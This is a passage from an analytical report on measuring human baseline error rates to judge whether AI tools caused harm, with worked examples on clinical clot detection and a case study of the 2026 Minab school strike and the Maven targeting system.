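A comparison site without the tool can help investigators estimate the unaided error rate. Suppose missed clots rise from 4% to 6% in the year the invented hospital installs its software, and from 5% to 6.5% at a neighbouring hospital that has none. If the first hospital's rate would also have risen by 1.5 percentage points without the software, its unaided rate in the second year would have been about 5.5%. Using that baseline instead of 4% lowers the excess fraction from 33% to 8%. The investigator should check whether the two hospitals' rates moved together over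 several earlier years.

### Planted cases and simulators

An organisation can also insert test cases with known answers into normal work, as Evans and her co-authors did with mammograms. This solves the problem of ground truth, and the person can't easily tell which cases are tests. But organisations can rarely plant enough cases to measure a low error rate. After n cases with no errors, the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate is about 3/n. If doctors make no errors in 300 planted cases, the true rate could still be almost 1%, and ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without an error.

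Planted cases tend to be more clear-cut than real ones because somebody has to be sure of the answer. If planted cases make a rare problem common, people will start looking for it.

Simulators let researchers stage emergencies that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. In 2014 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the results of an international study in which 14 licensed crews dealt with staged accidents in a full-scale nuclear control room simulator at Halden, Norway. In one scenario, a tube ruptured in a steam generator, and the crew had to identify and isolate the damaged unit. All 14 crews did so. In a harder version, some of the radiation readings had also failed, and 7 of the 14 crews did not identify and isolate the unit in the way the study required.

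The task and the definition of failure were the same in both versions, so a published error rate for "isolating a ruptured steam generator" would mean little without a description of what the crews could see. The sample is also small. With 14 crews, zero failures is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 19%, and 7 failures with a rate anywhere from 23% to 77%. Researchers can at least find out why crews fail, from recordings and interviews afterwards. In another scenario, crews were so absorbed in following a procedure that they didn't react to falling water levels displayed in front of them.

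### Human reliability tables

If nobody has measured the error rate for a task, an investigator may look for it in published tables of human error probabilities. Engineers have published such tables since the 1980s, mainly to predict how often operators would contribute to an accident in a nuclear plant.

The best-known set of human error probabilities comes from Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, which describes the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). The analyst splits a task into small steps and looks up a probability of error for each, then adjusts these for conditions such as stress and for the chance that one error makes another more likely. Finally, the analyst draws a tree of the possible sequences of events and adds up the probabilities of the branches that end in failure. If a nurse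 misreads a chart 1% of the time and a colleague fails to notice 10% of those errors, the pair fail 0.1% of the time. If the colleague tends to trust her and misses half of them, the figure is 0.5%.

The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, or HEART, which an engineer at Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board presented in 1985, is quicker. It has nine general types of task, each with a basic error probability, and 38 conditions that can raise it. The analyst judges how strongly each condition applies, on a scale from 0 to 1, and calculates a multiplier:

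multiplier = (maximum effect − 1) × strength + 1

In *Review of human reliability assessment methods*, written for Britain's safety regulator, Bell and Holroyd (2009) work through the example of an operator who has to restore a system to its original state by following a procedure. This task has a basic error probability of 0.003.

| Condition | Maximum effect | Strength | Multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
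| Inexperience | 3 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| A technique opposite to the usual one | 6 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Misperception of the risk | 4 | 0.8 | 3.4 |

The result is 0.003 × 1.8 × 6.0 × 3.4, or about 11%. The strengths are matters of opinion, though, and an analyst who put the second at 0.5 and the third at 0.4 would get about 4%.

Bell and Holroyd describe a 1997 study in which Kirwan and colleagues tested THERP, HEART and a third method. Thirty practitioners, ten per method, each estimated error probabilities for 30 tasks whose true values only the researchers knew. With each method the estimates correlated significantly with the true values, and no method outperformed the others, but practitioners did not apply them consistently enough. The correlation shows that practitioners can use the methods to separate error-prone tasks from safe ones, but not that they can distinguish an error rate of 3% from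 one of 6%, as an investigator with a break-even value of 3% would need to do.

The Halden study was less encouraging. Thirteen teams of analysts predicted how often crews would fail at each task, without knowing the results. Their predictions for the same task varied widely, even though all teams had the same detailed descriptions. Some predictions were too optimistic about the hardest tasks, and others were too pessimistic about recovery. Every crew that failed to start emergency cooling before the steam generators ran dry still started it before the reactor core was damaged, which most teams had considered less likely. No method's estimates were consistently too high or too low, so an investigator can't treat them as a safe upper or lower limit. A later study at a US plant simulator, also supported by the NRC, had largely similar findings.

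The tables are riskier to use outside the industries they came from. HPOG's *Human reliability analysis*, a briefing note from an oil and gas industry group, reports that HEART gives a complex task requiring a high level of comprehension and skill an average failure probability of 16%. Time pressure can multiply that by up to 11, with a cap at 100%. An investigator who classed the assessment of chest pain as such a task would start with an unaided rate of 16%. Because that is well above the 6% that doctors miss with the software in the invented hospital, the lower limit on the probability of necessity would be zero before anyone had looked at any patients.

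The tables are more useful for identifying conditions that probably made an error more likely, such as inexperience or time pressure. Newer collections draw on a wider range of evidence. NRC staff, for example, have compiled error data from nuclear operations, simulators, other industries, experiments and expert judgement. An investigator who uses a figure from such a collection should trace it to the original study and check whether the people and the task were similar to those in the incident.

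### Distortions in the count

Even a good study design gives misleading results if reviewers count errors differently in the two groups. Suppose doctors miss 5% of clots with or without the software. Reviewers check the assisted cases closely because the software is new, and find 90% of the errors, but they find only 60% in the unaided cases. The measured error rates are then 4.5% and 3%, so the software seems to account for a third of assisted errors even though it had no overall effect. The bias can also run the other way, such as when nobody rechecks patients the software rated low-risk.

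Reviewers should apply the same checks to a random sample from each group, without knowing which group a case came from. They can also estimate how many errors they miss by having two people review the same cases independently. If one reviewer finds 30 errors, the other finds 24, and 18 are on both lists, the estimated total is 30 × 24 / 18, or 40, although the two lists together contain only 36. The true number is probably higher, because errors that are hard for one reviewer to spot are usually hard for the other.

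The correct answer may be in dispute. Reviewers disagree about scans, a death certificate may name the wrong cause, and after a military strike the parties may disagree about how many civilians died. If the reference answer in a yes-or-no decision is wrong in 2% of cases at random, true error rates of 4% and 6% will appear as 5.8% and 7.8%, and the excess fraction will drop from 33% to 25%. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, about 200 of every 201 apparent errors would be mistakes in the reference answer.

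Mistakes in the reference answers are worse, and harder to find, when they favour one group. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (2023) warns that biased reference answers are impossible to detect from observational data alone, because a real difference between groups would look the same. The STANDING Together recommendations, published in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (2024), ask those who compile health data to document who decided on the labels and how the labels were generated. In a study of the unaided error rate, the people who settle the correct answer should not see the software's output. If they do, they may adopt its mistakes, and a doctor whose correct answer differed from the software's will then appear to have erred.

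Comparing error counts without their denominators can reverse the result. Suppose the invented hospital has 1,000 patients with clots, and reports of 12 missed clots in visits where the doctor used the software and 24 in visits where she didn't.

| Patients with clots whose doctor used the software | Miss rate with it | Miss rate without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 6% | 3% |
| 600 | 2% | 6% |

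The same 36 reports could make the software look harmful or helpful. Santoro notes that most electronic health records don't mark which decisions involved AI, though better logging could fix this. AI incident databases are even less useful here because they don't collect the errors people make without AI. Santoro adds that if reported AI harms double in a year, the systems may be failing more often, or people may be using them twice as much or reporting more of the failures.

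People also tend to take more care when they know someone is watching. If a researcher sits beside the doctor only in the unaided half of a study, the doctor's error rate might fall from its usual 5% to 4%, and the software will look worse than it is. Watching both halves the same way makes the comparison fairer, although both rates may then be lower than on an ordinary shift. Airlines have the same problem when they send observers on normal flights.

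### Who the humans were

When a vendor or a published paper supplies a human error rate, the investigator should ask who the humans were. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) examined well-known claims that machine-learning systems had outperformed people. Some of the studies behind those claims didn't report how many people took part, how the researchers recruited them or how much their scores varied, and one claim about classifying images was based on a single person's performance.

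Cowley and colleagues recommend giving people and software the same cases, or cases matched as closely as possible, and running a small pilot to check that participants understand the task. Researchers should also report the spread between participants, and should not take the test themselves. The spread matters to an investigator because an average can hide differences between people. If half of a department's doctors miss 1% of clots and the other half miss 7%, the average is 4%, but neither half performs at that level.

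Who should take part in a baseline study depends on its purpose. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing AI systems with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. That may suit a study of general intelligence, but the missed clot calls for a comparison with emergency doctors. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to state how many people took part and how they recruited them. It asks developers without a human baseline to explain why and to offer another reference point, such as expert judgement, along with how they obtained it. An investigator could reasonably ask the same of a hospital or a vendor.

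### When to withhold a tool, and when to start measuring

Withholding a tool at random is unethical when good evidence already shows that it prevents serious harm to people like those in the study. It is also hard to justify when staff have come to depend on the tool and can't work safely without it. It is much easier to defend when experts disagree about whether the tool helps. If a hospital can't install the software everywhere at once, it can draw lots to decide which departments get it first, which gives a randomised comparison without taking the tool away from anyone.

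If a hospital hid only the "low" ratings, so that high-risk patients kept the protection of an alarm, doctors would soon work out that a blank screen meant "low". To prevent this, the hospital would have to hide some "high" ratings too, which brings back the original objection. Silent running with a prompt outside review is usually better. If a randomised trial goes ahead, an independent committee should check the results at fixed points and stop the trial if either group is clearly doing worse.

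Most of these problems are smaller if error rates are measured before the tool goes into use, when nobody has to give up a safeguard. Doctors are still practised at working without it, and it has not yet influenced their notes or their choice of tests. After a few years of use, there may be no comparable unaided decisions left to measure, particularly if doctors also consult other AI systems.

A modest baseline sample can be enough. Suppose the invented hospital runs its software silently for six months, during which doctors miss 20 of 500 clots, or 4%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.6% to 6.1%. If doctors later miss 6% with the software, the break-even value is 3%. The interval includes that value, so the baseline is too imprecise to show whether the unaided rate is above or below it. If they later miss 15%, the break-even value is 7.5%, and the whole interval lies below it.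 As long as nothing else important has changed, those 500 cases would support a finding that the software probably made the difference.

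## Military targeting

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, missiles destroyed a primary school in the city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The US military was using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and can suggest targets. Critics soon blamed AI for the strike. Nine months later, the public record still doesn't show whether the strike would have happened without Maven. The Pentagon hasn't released its investigation, and there is no good figure for how often military staff choose a wrong target without AI.

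### The record so far

The best-established facts are about the site and the weapon. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis, says the school's building once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images show that between 2013 and 2016 the building was fenced off and given three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink decoration on its walls. Amnesty International concluded that guided weapons hit the school directly, along with 12 structures in the base next door, so a stray missile is an unlikely explanation. According to ProPublica, the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking beside the school, and the US is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks.

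On March 7, President Trump blamed Iran for the strike. In late June he still said "I don't think it was us", according to 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (CENTCOM), had already come close to accepting responsibility on May 19, when he said that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, as Shalev reports in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026).

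Most of the public information about how the school became a target comes from unnamed officials. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies target data, still had an entry labelling the building as military, and CENTCOM officers reportedly took their coordinates from it without checking. An analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. But the tool was not linked to the official target database, which dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry.

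In July, CNN's sources added that senior commanders had bypassed warnings. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes these as alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform that told users to re-verify old intelligence. Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* says commanders ignored them for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. As far as these reports show, the alerts concerned the age of the data, and none identified a school. The rush is well documented, and O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) gives more than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month.

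In October, Bloomberg described Maven's role in the strike, citing people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. According to the summary in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), military records still listed the site as an IRGC facility, and Maven recommended it as one of the sites for the first day. Some CENTCOM staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site beforehand, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts.

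The Pentagon's investigation could confirm or correct much of this. Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that the US had opened a formal investigation after a preliminary assessment found the US at fault. A general from outside CENTCOM reportedly submitted a first version in April. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In October the Pentagon was planning to withhold them until after the November 3 midterm elections, according to *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (Common Dreams, 2026). They were still unpublished when O'Connor wrote on November 26.

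A UN fact-finding mission has published a report, A/HRC/63/61, dated September 14. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the US was responsible for strikes on the school and on a sports facility, and that both were war crimes, according to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) adds that the mission considered US forces reckless. The mission counted two missiles and 157 dead at the school, including 123 children. Iranian state media report 182 dead, and Just Security reports three missiles. Shalev reports that the mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply, so it had no American answers about how planners chose the school.

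### Human error or overreliance on AI

The first detailed account of the cause, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), reported on March 18 that the fault lay with the people who compile target lists from intelligence and satellite photos, not with the software. Its sources were former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. They thought the base had been a "deliberate target", meaning one that planners select in advance, and that it came from a list the US had built over decades. The military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. Human reviewers would have looked at the site in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike and could have asked for a computer-vision check for changes, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

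Bloomberg's October report is compatible with most of this. The error can have originated in an outdated entry made by people even if Maven then recommended the site and staff trusted the recommendation. The two accounts differ on how much the recommendation mattered. It may have added nothing if planners had already put the school on the list for the first day, but it may have been decisive if they were choosing among thousands of possible sites and took this one because Maven recommended it. Bloomberg's sources seem to have been closer to the evidence, since they were involved in the review, but they are also unnamed.

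It is also unclear which of Maven's functions affected the school. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites the Pentagon's chief AI officer, who said in March that Maven combined radar, imagery and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. Maven also identified the unit best placed to strike a target and proposed how to attack it. If Maven only matched a ship to a target that people had chosen, it had no part in the misidentification. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that CENTCOM declined to comment on AI's role.

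The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. He is probably right, but decision support always leaves the final decision to a person. It is not known whether that person would have approved the school as a target without Maven's recommendation.

### Which pattern fits

The reports best fit one of the four patterns of AI involvement, in which the AI passes on an error in its data. Just Security suggests that the software may have "laundered" the old label into the strike plan by making it look like the product of careful analysis. The other patterns are still possible, and each would leave different traces.

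| Pattern | What it would mean at Minab | Evidence that would support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The AI passed on an error in the data | Maven recommended the school because of the old label | An archived copy of Maven stops recommending the school once someone corrects the label |
| The AI failed to catch a human error | Planners had already chosen the school, and Maven raised no objection | Planners' lists include the school before Maven's first output about it |
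| People ignored the software | Commanders saw the warning about old data and went ahead | Logs show who dismissed the warning, and when |
| The AI introduced the error | Maven treated the school as part of the base although its data separated them | The data that Maven received already listed the building as a school |

The last row is the least likely, given how many reports mention the old label. The first and third could both be true. The reports don't establish whether the platform with the warnings was part of Maven. If it was, the same system recommended the school and showed commanders a warning to check the data first. An investigator would then blame the software too much by looking only at the recommendation, or too little by looking only at the warning.

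Correcting the label and rerunning Maven would explain its output, but not why people agreed with it. To learn why they agreed, the investigator needs target lists, messages and drafts from before the recommendation, along with the interviews the military has already conducted. Cohen's sources say that CENTCOM has "locked down" the interviews and that only a handful of officers may see them.

A blinded review would also help, and it is easier to make realistic here than in an emergency department because targeting staff normally work from files. Fresh officers could review a batch of target files with the old labels and no Maven recommendations, with as much time for each file as CENTCOM's staff had. A second group could review the same batch with recommendations included. Every targeting officer has presumably heard of Minab, so the batch would need similar sites, such as clinics or schools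 that opened in former barracks.

### What to compare the strike with

If Maven's recommendation is the suspected cause, the main comparison is with the same CENTCOM staff preparing for the same day without Maven's recommendations. They would have used the same database with the same wrong label. An IRGC naval base near the Strait of Hormuz is an obvious target for the first day of a war with Iran, and the US hit 12 other structures there. US forces would quite likely have struck the school anyway, in which case Maven would not be a but-for cause.

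The answer is less clear if the suspected cause is the decision to adopt Maven. The comparison is then with the older process, in which staff spent hours on a target list that Maven helps to produce in minutes. Staff who used those hours to compare old and new satellite images would probably have noticed the fence and the sports field, but hours spent copying coordinates between programs would not have saved anyone. Repeated reviews left the entry unchanged, which is a reason to doubt the older process. A slower process would also have reached fewer sites that day, so the investigator should find out how high the base ranked.

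The hour of the strike also matters, because the missiles arrived during morning lessons and the same mistake at night would have destroyed an empty building. If Maven brought the strike forward by half a day, it could be a but-for cause of the deaths, though not of the misidentification. But it would be a coincidence that the earlier strike fell during lessons, and so a poor reason to change the software.

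A third comparison uses the law of war, which requires people who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Just Security argues that using years-old data on a fixed site is hard to reconcile with this duty when public satellite images showed the site's conversion. A planner who met the standard would have spared the school with or without Maven. This comparison helps in judging fault, but it doesn't show what CENTCOM's staff would have done without Maven. Just Security considers a criminal case against commanders weak unless somebody specifically warned them of the misclassification, and the alerts that CNN's sources describe are less specific than that.

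The Defense Department adopted a plan in 2022 to reduce civilian harm and hired about 166 people to carry it out, but it eliminated their positions under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth (Crootof, 2026, *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*). None of the reports attributes the cuts to Maven, so the comparison process should also have the smaller staff, and the cuts don't count as an effect of the AI. Investigators can still name the cuts as a contributing factor if the specialists would normally have checked a site like this one.

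### Would an AI have spotted the school?

Albergotti also argues that AI "would not be likely to make" this error. AI can take in far more information than human analysts, and a closer look at satellite images or an internet search could have prevented the strike. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

This is plausible as a claim about what AI can do. A current model with internet access would very likely have found the school if asked whether there was one at those coordinates. But if Bloomberg's sources are right, the AI that the military used recommended the school as a target. The relevant AI-alone error rate is that of Maven as the military had set it up, with an outdated database. A better setup belongs in the recommendations for prevention.

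Hindsight also makes the search look easier than it was. Anyone who knows about Minab knows what to search for, but a planner with 1,000 sites doesn't know which of them contains a school. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare every site with public services such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for people to review. Such a tool would also raise false alarms, for example over a clinic that closed years ago or a mosque inside a barracks. If it flagged 200 of the 1,000 sites and an analyst needed 30 minutes to clear each one, the review would take 100 hours, or about a working day for a dozen analysts, which seems worthwhile. But commanders who bypassed the existing warnings because they were in a hurry might have bypassed these as well.

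Researchers could test the claim in peacetime by taking a few hundred sites from old target lists, establishing what each one is today, and having both the proposed tool and a team of analysts classify them from the information available to planners. The sample would need many sites that had changed from military to civilian use. The results would include error rates for the tool alone and for unaided analysts on this kind of mistake, along with the false alarms from each.

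### Crootof's argument for blaming the process

Crootof, a law professor, blames a deeply flawed process for choosing targets and thinks it would be a mistake to blame the technology, even if investigators confirm that AI played a role. In her view, AI spreads the effects of bad data faster and amplifies people's existing biases, and keeping a human in the loop doesn't solve this because people defer to machines. But careful design can mitigate most of these problems, and the US military had developed ways to reduce mistaken strikes but abandoned those methods. She also disputes that extra checks make a military less effective, citing evidence from special operations, where success rates rose as the rate of civilian harm fell.

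Her argument about prevention is strong. She wrote in April, and later reports of bypassed warnings and absent specialists support it. An unlinked database is dangerous regardless of what software is used, if any. She also notes that US military contractors are indemnified against product liability. A finding against Maven would therefore put little financial pressure on its maker, and the changes would have to come from the Pentagon.

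Crootof's argument is less conclusive about causation than about blame. Maven was part of the process, and a careless process may produce a particular disaster only because it includes a fast recommender that people trust. In that case, the process and the recommender are both but-for causes. "The process" is also such a broad term that almost any AI failure can be redescribed as a failure of the process that let it through, so it is hard to imagine evidence about Maven that would count against her view. An investigator who agrees with her about who deserves the blame still has to find out whether the school would have been on the list without the software.

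### Errors by people without AI

People have made similar mistakes with no reported AI recommender. Just Security cites the 1999 US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which reportedly happened because planners relied on an outdated map. In October 2015 a US aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed at least 42 people. In August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians, seven of them children, after operators mistook an aid worker for a militant. Crootof attributes both Afghan strikes to confirmation bias, with operators reading ambiguous information as evidence that they had a legitimate target. These cases show that people could have made the error at Minab without AI, but not how common such errors are, because the total number of comparable targeting decisions is missing.

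CNA, a US research organisation, is the source of the best-known figure. Crootof quotes its finding, from a study of more than 2,000 incidents, that misidentification caused half of all the civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan. It would be easy to mistake this for an error rate of 50%. But the denominator is the number of harmful incidents, and an error rate needs the number of decisions. Two invented wars show the difference:

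| | War A | War B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strikes | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Incidents of civilian harm | 100 | 100 |
| Incidents due to misidentification | 50 | 50 |
| Misidentification as a share of incidents | 50% | 50% |
| Harmful misidentifications per 100 strikes | 5 | 0.25 |

Misidentification's share of incidents can also change even if people identify targets as accurately as before. Suppose the forces in War A switch to smaller bombs, and incidents in which bystanders die near a correctly identified target fall from 50 to 10. Misidentification then accounts for 83% of incidents. If the military had introduced an AI tool in the same year, a careless reader might conclude that the tool was confusing people. CNA's figure shows that misidentification was a common way for US forces to harm civilians in Afghanistan, so an investigator shouldn't treat misidentification as a sign of AI.

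Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal came closer to measuring the share of strikes that killed civilians in *The Uncounted*, a 2017 investigation for The New York Times Magazine. They surveyed 103 air strike sites in three areas of northern Iraq, where a US-led coalition was fighting Islamic State. About one in five of the coalition strikes had killed civilians. That is 31 times the rate by the coalition's own count, which was 89 of more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq, or about one in 157.

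A gap of that size can reverse a finding. Suppose an investigator finds that 5% of AI-assisted strikes in a campaign kill civilians. If the coalition's rate is the unaided baseline, the excess fraction is 87%, and the AI looks like the probable cause in any given case. If Khan and Gopal's rate is the baseline, AI-assisted strikes kill civilians a quarter as often as unaided ones, and the lower limit on the probability of necessity is zero.

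Both figures count strikes that killed civilians for any reason, so neither is a rate of misidentification. Khan and Gopal found no discernible Islamic State target nearby in about half of the strikes that killed civilians. This suggests roughly one strike in ten killed civilians with no evident military target, which may be the nearest thing to an unaided error rate in this field. It is still a poor match for Minab. Fighters may have left before the survey, and the three areas were not a random sample of Iraq. Strikes on militants moving through towns are also very different from an attack on fixed sites that planners had years to check. The right baseline for Minab is probably much lower than one in ten, but nobody has measured it.

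In more recent wars, people may not have made any targeting decisions without AI. In February 2024 the US struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and a CENTCOM official said that machine learning had helped to identify them. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, describes this as the first time the US military had publicly said so about individual strikes. Investigators can't assume that later strikes, or all earlier ones, were planned without AI.

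### Accuracy figures for Maven and Lavender

Two accuracy figures for military AI are often cited, both from 2024. The first comes from Pentagon data on Maven, published by Bloomberg and repeated by Air Force Times. Maven correctly identified objects such as tanks in images about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because image recognition has improved a lot and Maven has since gained language models.

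Even in 2024, figures for recognising tanks would have been little help with a case like Minab, because an analyst can recognise a tank from what is in the picture but needs records and pictures from different years to know whether a building still belongs to a navy. There is also no figure for analysts working with Maven, which is how the military uses it.

Lavender, a system that Israel reportedly used in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants, had a reported error rate of 10%. The figure comes from a 2024 investigation by Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that about two weeks into the war, staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked, found that around 90% had links to Hamas, and the army then approved wide use of the lists. Israel's military denies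 using AI to identify militants. It describes the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and says analysts examine each target independently.

If the officers' account is accurate, the 10% is the error rate of the AI alone among the people Lavender marked. It doesn't include militants Lavender missed. If the sample had 300 people, sampling error alone would allow a rate from about 7% to 14%. The ground truth is a bigger source of uncertainty, because the checkers were intelligence staff who may have used some of the same information as the software, and a "link" to Hamas can be loose. Abraham's sources also said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people. At a 10% error rate, up to about 3,700 of them would have been wrongly marked.

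Accounts differ on how many of those errors the human check caught. Some of the officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. A check like that would catch very few wrong identifications, so the assisted error rate would be close to Lavender's own. The military describes an independent examination of each target, which could have made the assisted rate much lower.

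Abraham's report includes no human error rate for comparison, so the 10% error rate can't show whether Lavender raised or lowered the chance of a wrong identification. Either way, many deaths might not have occurred without Lavender, since officers working by hand could hardly have marked 37,000 people in the same time.

### The Vincennes

Disputes over whether to blame the operator or the machine are older than modern AI. On July 3, 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Crootof calls automation bias a primary cause. In her account, the ship's Aegis combat system mislabelled the airliner with a fighter jet icon, and the crew accepted the label despite contradictory data. O'Connor writes that later investigations attributed the shootdown to errors by overwhelmed personnel.

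The disagreement is partly about where the wrong label came from. The US Navy's investigation concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, that a crew member had probably linked a military transponder signal from another aircraft to the airliner, and that the crew then treated the airliner as a fighter. On that account, a person made the original error and the display showed it to everyone else. Investigators could reach this conclusion because the ship had recorded its data. Crew members remembered the plane descending towards them, but the recordings showed that it had been climbing.

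The captain of the *Sides*, a US frigate nearby, had been following the same aircraft and decided that it was not a threat. As a rough human comparison, this shows that a competent officer could judge the aircraft correctly, but it is a single case, and the *Sides*, unlike the *Vincennes*, was not in a gun battle with Iranian boats.

### Secrecy and unexamined strikes

To measure its unaided error rate, a military would first have to find its own errors. Cohen explains that the US normally assesses a notable strike in three stages. The first two establish basic facts, such as whether the strike hit its intended target. In the third, analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. By early July, nobody had ordered the third stage for the Minab strike, which Cohen's sources called unprecedented for a noteworthy strike. A US official said the formal investigation was meant to replace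 that stage. Either way, commanders were still launching strikes without the findings such a review would provide.

Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards. Without such checks, he said, "you can’t say whether your tools are making things better or worse". The strikes that get attention are a biased sample, because they tend to be the ones that killed many people. If 1% of the 13,000 targets in the first month were misidentified, and 10 of those 130 strikes killed enough civilians to make the news, the public would see an error rate below 0.1%. A missile that hits an empty warehouse instead of an arms depot may never be counted as an error.

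Ground truth is also harder to establish after a strike than in a hospital. Outsiders often can't visit the site, the missile may have destroyed the evidence, and both sides have reasons to misreport who was there. Even for the Minab strike, one of the most closely studied of the war, counts of the dead differ by about 25. Missed targets are almost never detected, because nobody investigates an arms depot that planners wrongly left off the target list.

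A random sample would avoid much of this bias. The Pentagon could select 500 of the 13,000 targets at random and have analysts establish what each site was on the day of the strike, without telling them which ones Maven had recommended. If 5 had been misidentified, the error rate would be about 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.4% to 2.3%. Comparing the targets that Maven recommended with those that people nominated would help establish a human baseline, if the two groups contained similar kinds of sites. The Pentagon could then publish the rates and its definition of an error without naming any targets.

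## Clinical decision support

Medicine has better baselines for human error than military targeting or aviation. Doctors make the same kinds of decision thousands of times a day, a biopsy or later scan often shows who was right, and researchers can randomly choose which doctors get a tool. Screening programmes can also count many of the cancers they missed, because those cancers become apparent within a few years.

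Published baselines seldom fit a given incident. A study may cover inpatients when the incident happened in an emergency department, or have two radiologists read each scan when the hospital had one. Few studies of the newest tools include an unaided group. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues note in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (2026) that researchers typically evaluate language models retrospectively.

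### Counting diagnostic errors

Researchers usually count diagnostic errors by reviewing patients' records. For a 2024 study in JAMA Internal Medicine, Auerbach and colleagues randomly sampled 2,428 adults who had died or moved to intensive care at 29 US academic hospitals in 2019. They excluded some groups, such as patients on comfort care (Practical Reviews, *Harm of Diagnostic Errors in Hospitalized Adults*). Two trained clinicians checked each record for a missed or delayed diagnosis. According to Healio's *Harmful diagnostic errors common among hospitalized patients* (2024), 23% of the patients had experienced a diagnostic error, and errors contributed to harm or death in 17.8%.

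That 23% doesn't apply to ordinary patients, because a missed diagnosis is one reason people end up in intensive care. Suppose a hospital makes diagnostic errors with 5% of its 10,000 patients. If 20% of those 500 later die or need intensive care, compared with 4% of the others, the researchers would be sampling from 480 patients, of whom 100 (21%) had an error. Jeffrey Schnipper, one of the researchers, said in a Brigham and Women's Hospital press release that the study "does not tell us the overall frequency of diagnostic errors in the hospital". The Hospitalist's *Diagnostic Errors in Hospitalized Patients* explains that researchers choose such patients because they would have to read a great many random records to find enough harmful errors.

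The unaided error rate has to cover all patients for whom clinicians faced the same decision, including those who did well. The figure for patients who died or became much sicker is tempting to an investigator because the patient in the incident usually did too.

Newer estimates cover broader groups. For *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, two clinicians read, in random order, the records of Swiss patients admitted to internal medicine in 2022 until they had found at least 50 patients with a diagnostic error. They found errors in 52 of 347 patients (15%), and the errors harmed 43 of the 52.

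*Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* counts patients admitted with an emergency, such as a stroke, who had visited an emergency department shortly before, then subtracts the visits expected anyway. Among stroke patients, 9.7% had a suspicious earlier visit and the background rate was 4.0%, which leaves 5.7%. This method comes closest to the case of the man with the clot, although it misses patients who died before they could return.

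| Patients | Estimated rate of diagnostic error |
| --- | --- |
| US inpatients who died or moved to intensive care | 23% |
| Swiss internal medicine inpatients | 15% |
| Patients with selected emergency conditions | 4.0% (looking back 14 days) or 5.3% (30 days) |
| US outpatients | 5.1% |

The outpatient figure comes from an older estimate, cited in *Augmentation or erosion?*, that combined three large studies. The measured error rate also depends on how hard reviewers look. Healio mentions another study of hospital patients that found diagnostic errors in only 10 of nearly 1,000 adverse events, because its reviewers hadn't specifically screened for them.

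In the invented hospital, doctors miss 6% of clots with the software, so the break-even value is 3%. Every rate in the table is above 3%, but none measures how often doctors miss a clot when a patient has one, so the rates aren't evidence against the software being the cause.

### Breast screening in Sweden

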